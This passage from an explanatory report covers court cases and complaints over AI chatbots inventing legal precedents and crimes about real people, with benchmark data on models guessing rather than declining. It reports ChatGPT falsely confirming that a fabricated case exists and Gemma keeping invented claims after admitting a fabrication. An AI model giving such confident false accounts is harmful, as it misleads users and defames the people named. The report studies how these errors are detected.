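Some of the false material cited other false material. "Varghese" cited six further decisions that do not exist as cited, one of which also appeared in the lawyers' brief, and a decision called "Petersen" cited itself as a precedent. ChatGPT had first asserted, without citing any case law, that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and then invented cases that supported the assertion. This resembles snowballing, but the lawyer had asked for such cases, so ChatGPT could have invented them in response to the request alone.

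When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. Asking a model to confirm its own answer in the same conversation is a weak check because the earlier answer is still part of its input.

Looking up the cases did expose the fabrication. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of them, the judge couldn't either, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that "Varghese" was not genuine. Mata's lawyer had also searched for the full text of "Varghese" and found nothing, but he testified that he thought ChatGPT's cases might be unpublished or hard to access. A failed search often proves little, but this one was stronger evidence because the citation pointed to a published volume and a different case appeared there.

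Checking only that each cited case exists would have missed other errors. "Varghese" cited real decisions, with correct citations, that did not contain the quoted words or support the point. Finding these errors requires reading the decisions. Nobody tried resampling, but it would probably have exposed the invented cases, since Agrawal and colleagues found that models tend to give varying answers about who wrote an invented reference. A careful reader could have become suspicious without a search, because "Varghese" starts as a claim about a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger who was refused boarding.

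In June 2023, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, and he faulted the lawyers in large part for defending the invented cases after others had questioned whether they were real.

### A false conviction in Norway

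Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen who has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The European privacy group noyb took up his case and reproduced the answer in its *Complaint* (2025). The answer gave his correct home town and number of sons, and approximately the right age gap between them.

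The answer's first sentence described him as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event". The later claims about a crime, a trial, a prison sentence and national press coverage all depended on that event. The opening may have led the model to generate the rest, much as a wrong "yes" or "no" did in the snowballing experiments, but nobody has tested this by changing the first sentence.

It isn't clear where the true details came from. They could have come from training data, chance, or Holmen himself, since the question was one of a string of prompts in August 2024, according to Silicon UK's report on the complaint. The Decoder reported that noyb said ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off, but Holmen could still have given the details earlier in the same chat. The true details could mislead someone who checked only the home town and the family and then trusted the rest.

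The Decoder also ran an informal resampling check by asking ChatGPT and four other chatbots about the matter. None repeated the false claim, which suggests that the error was arbitrary, although ChatGPT had changed since Holmen asked his question. noyb says other accounts could reproduce the answer but has not published evidence. If noyb is right, resampling might have missed the error.

According to an AFP report in Dawn (2025), noyb said that ChatGPT stopped identifying Holmen as a murderer after an update that let it search the web. But OpenAI told the BBC that it had also updated its models, so search may be only part of the reason.

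Search would probably catch this error even though little has been published about Holmen. A crime that shocked a whole country would have been widely reported, so finding no reports is strong evidence that it didn't happen. Finding no page about his birthplace, however, would be almost no help in judging whether a claimed birthplace was right.

noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It relies on the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The first request is easier to carry out than the second. OpenAI can delete a saved conversation, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out that a model can produce a false claim that isn't stored anywhere. Blocking certain answers would stop the claim from appearing without giving the model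 any correct information.

noyb's case log shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The commission was still handling the complaint in October 2026, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, who also asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data under the GDPR.

### Accusations that led to more accusations

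The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual offences and other crimes. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 and notes that Google does not contend they are true. The conversation details come from Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v. Google* (2025), and no court has tested them yet.

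The true details included his wife's name, his work in film and the names of real news outlets. According to Starbuck, false claims repeatedly led to others:

- When he asked Google's chatbot Bard for its sources, it listed articles, videos and books that did not exist.
- When asked to elaborate on a magazine article that did not exist, Gemma, a later Google model, added new violent incidents.
- When pressed, Gemma admitted that it had fabricated the accusations of sexual abuse. It then wrote that the women, whom it had also invented, had really complained about mistreatment at work.

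In the last example, Gemma corrected one claim but kept another that depended on the same invention.

These exchanges don't show how much of the chain came from the model's own earlier text, because each new question also invited more false claims. Asking how many victims someone has, for example, assumes that there are some. A Google spokesperson quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* said that a creative user can prompt a chatbot to produce something misleading. The spokesperson also said that most of the allegations related to Bard hallucinations that Google had addressed in 2023, but the 22 outputs at issue all date from 2025.

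Resampling would probably have caught some of the false details but missed the main accusations. Gemma gave different names for the supposed accusers in answers to different questions, and two names for a nonexistent ex-wife. But accusations of sexual misconduct recurred, and the false claim that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 appears four times among the 22 outputs. This inference relies on outputs that Starbuck's side selected, because nobody has published a full set of answers to one fixed prompt.

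Opening the cited links was a more reliable check. Starbuck alleges that the links were dead or led to pages without the stated content. For one false claim, Gemma also cited a real document, the congressional report on the riot, but the report doesn't mention him. A program would have had to read the report to catch this error.

Starbuck also relies on what Google's chatbots wrote about themselves, including that they had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed them to harm political opponents. Google objected that he was calling its AI unreliable while asking the court to believe these statements. Adams let him rely on them because a Delaware court at this stage asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The statements are very weak evidence of fact. A language model doesn't normally have access to a count of what it has told other users,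 so the exact figure may also be made up.

Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google on July 24, 2026, but did not decide whether the allegations are true. Because both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) still treated this as an open question in September. In an earlier suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the evidence showed that ChatGPT had displayed warnings and that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have believed the false output.

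### A search summary its sources didn't support

AI products that search the web can also generate false claims. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates for search results. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River alleges that the cited sources did not support the statement, and it seeks more than $100 million. Customers cancelled contracts after the summary appeared.

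A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. The account describes one false statement and no later ones built on it. If Wolf River is right about the sources, a program could have caught the error without another search by testing whether the cited pages entailed the sentence. Nobody has reported running that test. Resampling might have missed the error if the same pages had led the model to repeat it each time.

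### What the cases can't measure

These cases show that such failures happen and can harm private citizens, businesses, and judges whose names appear on decisions they never wrote. The cases can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen, because people sue over serious falsehoods they discover, and nobody counts the correct answers or the falsehoods that went unnoticed.

Even a very low error rate could regularly produce false claims about real people. Suppose chatbots answer 10 million questions about people each day and falsely accuse someone of a crime in one answer per million. That would make ten false accusations a day, but a test of 6,000 questions would have only a 0.6% chance of catching one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers with no false accusations. Ordinary benchmarks can measure common errors,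 but they are far too small to rule out rare and very damaging ones.

### How often models guess

One common failure is guessing instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 short questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*:

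| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model does not answer correctly. A model that answers a fraction A of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate h therefore gives false answers to (1 − A) · h of all questions. If A is 60%, a rate of 59% means false answers to about 24% of all questions, and a rate of 4% means false answers to under 2%.

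A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate either. In one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The firm's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that ranking, at 67%, but its score of 43 implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong. It seems to have guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

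Scores have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra led the 2026 ranking with 44.

AA-Omniscience doesn't focus on people. OpenAI's PersonQA does, but its results for o3 and ChatGPT agent are from 2025. The rate OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 isn't specific to people. Fortune (2026) also found that OpenAI changed that rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

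A model's error rate on short questions doesn't show whether its error rate in long text will be higher or lower. A short question forces the model to address one fact, but in a biography it can leave out facts it doesn't know. A model that guesses on 59% of the hard questions it can't answer correctly could so have a much lower share of false claims in a biography. But a model that declines a direct question about someone's career may still invent a job for that person in a biography, where nothing in the prompt leads it to consider whether it knows.

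Asking each question separately also can't reveal errors that build on earlier ones, such as the new complaints Gemma attributed to women it had invented. Researchers could measure the difference by asking a model for the same facts both separately and in long answers, then counting how often the long answers misstate facts the model had declined to give when asked directly.
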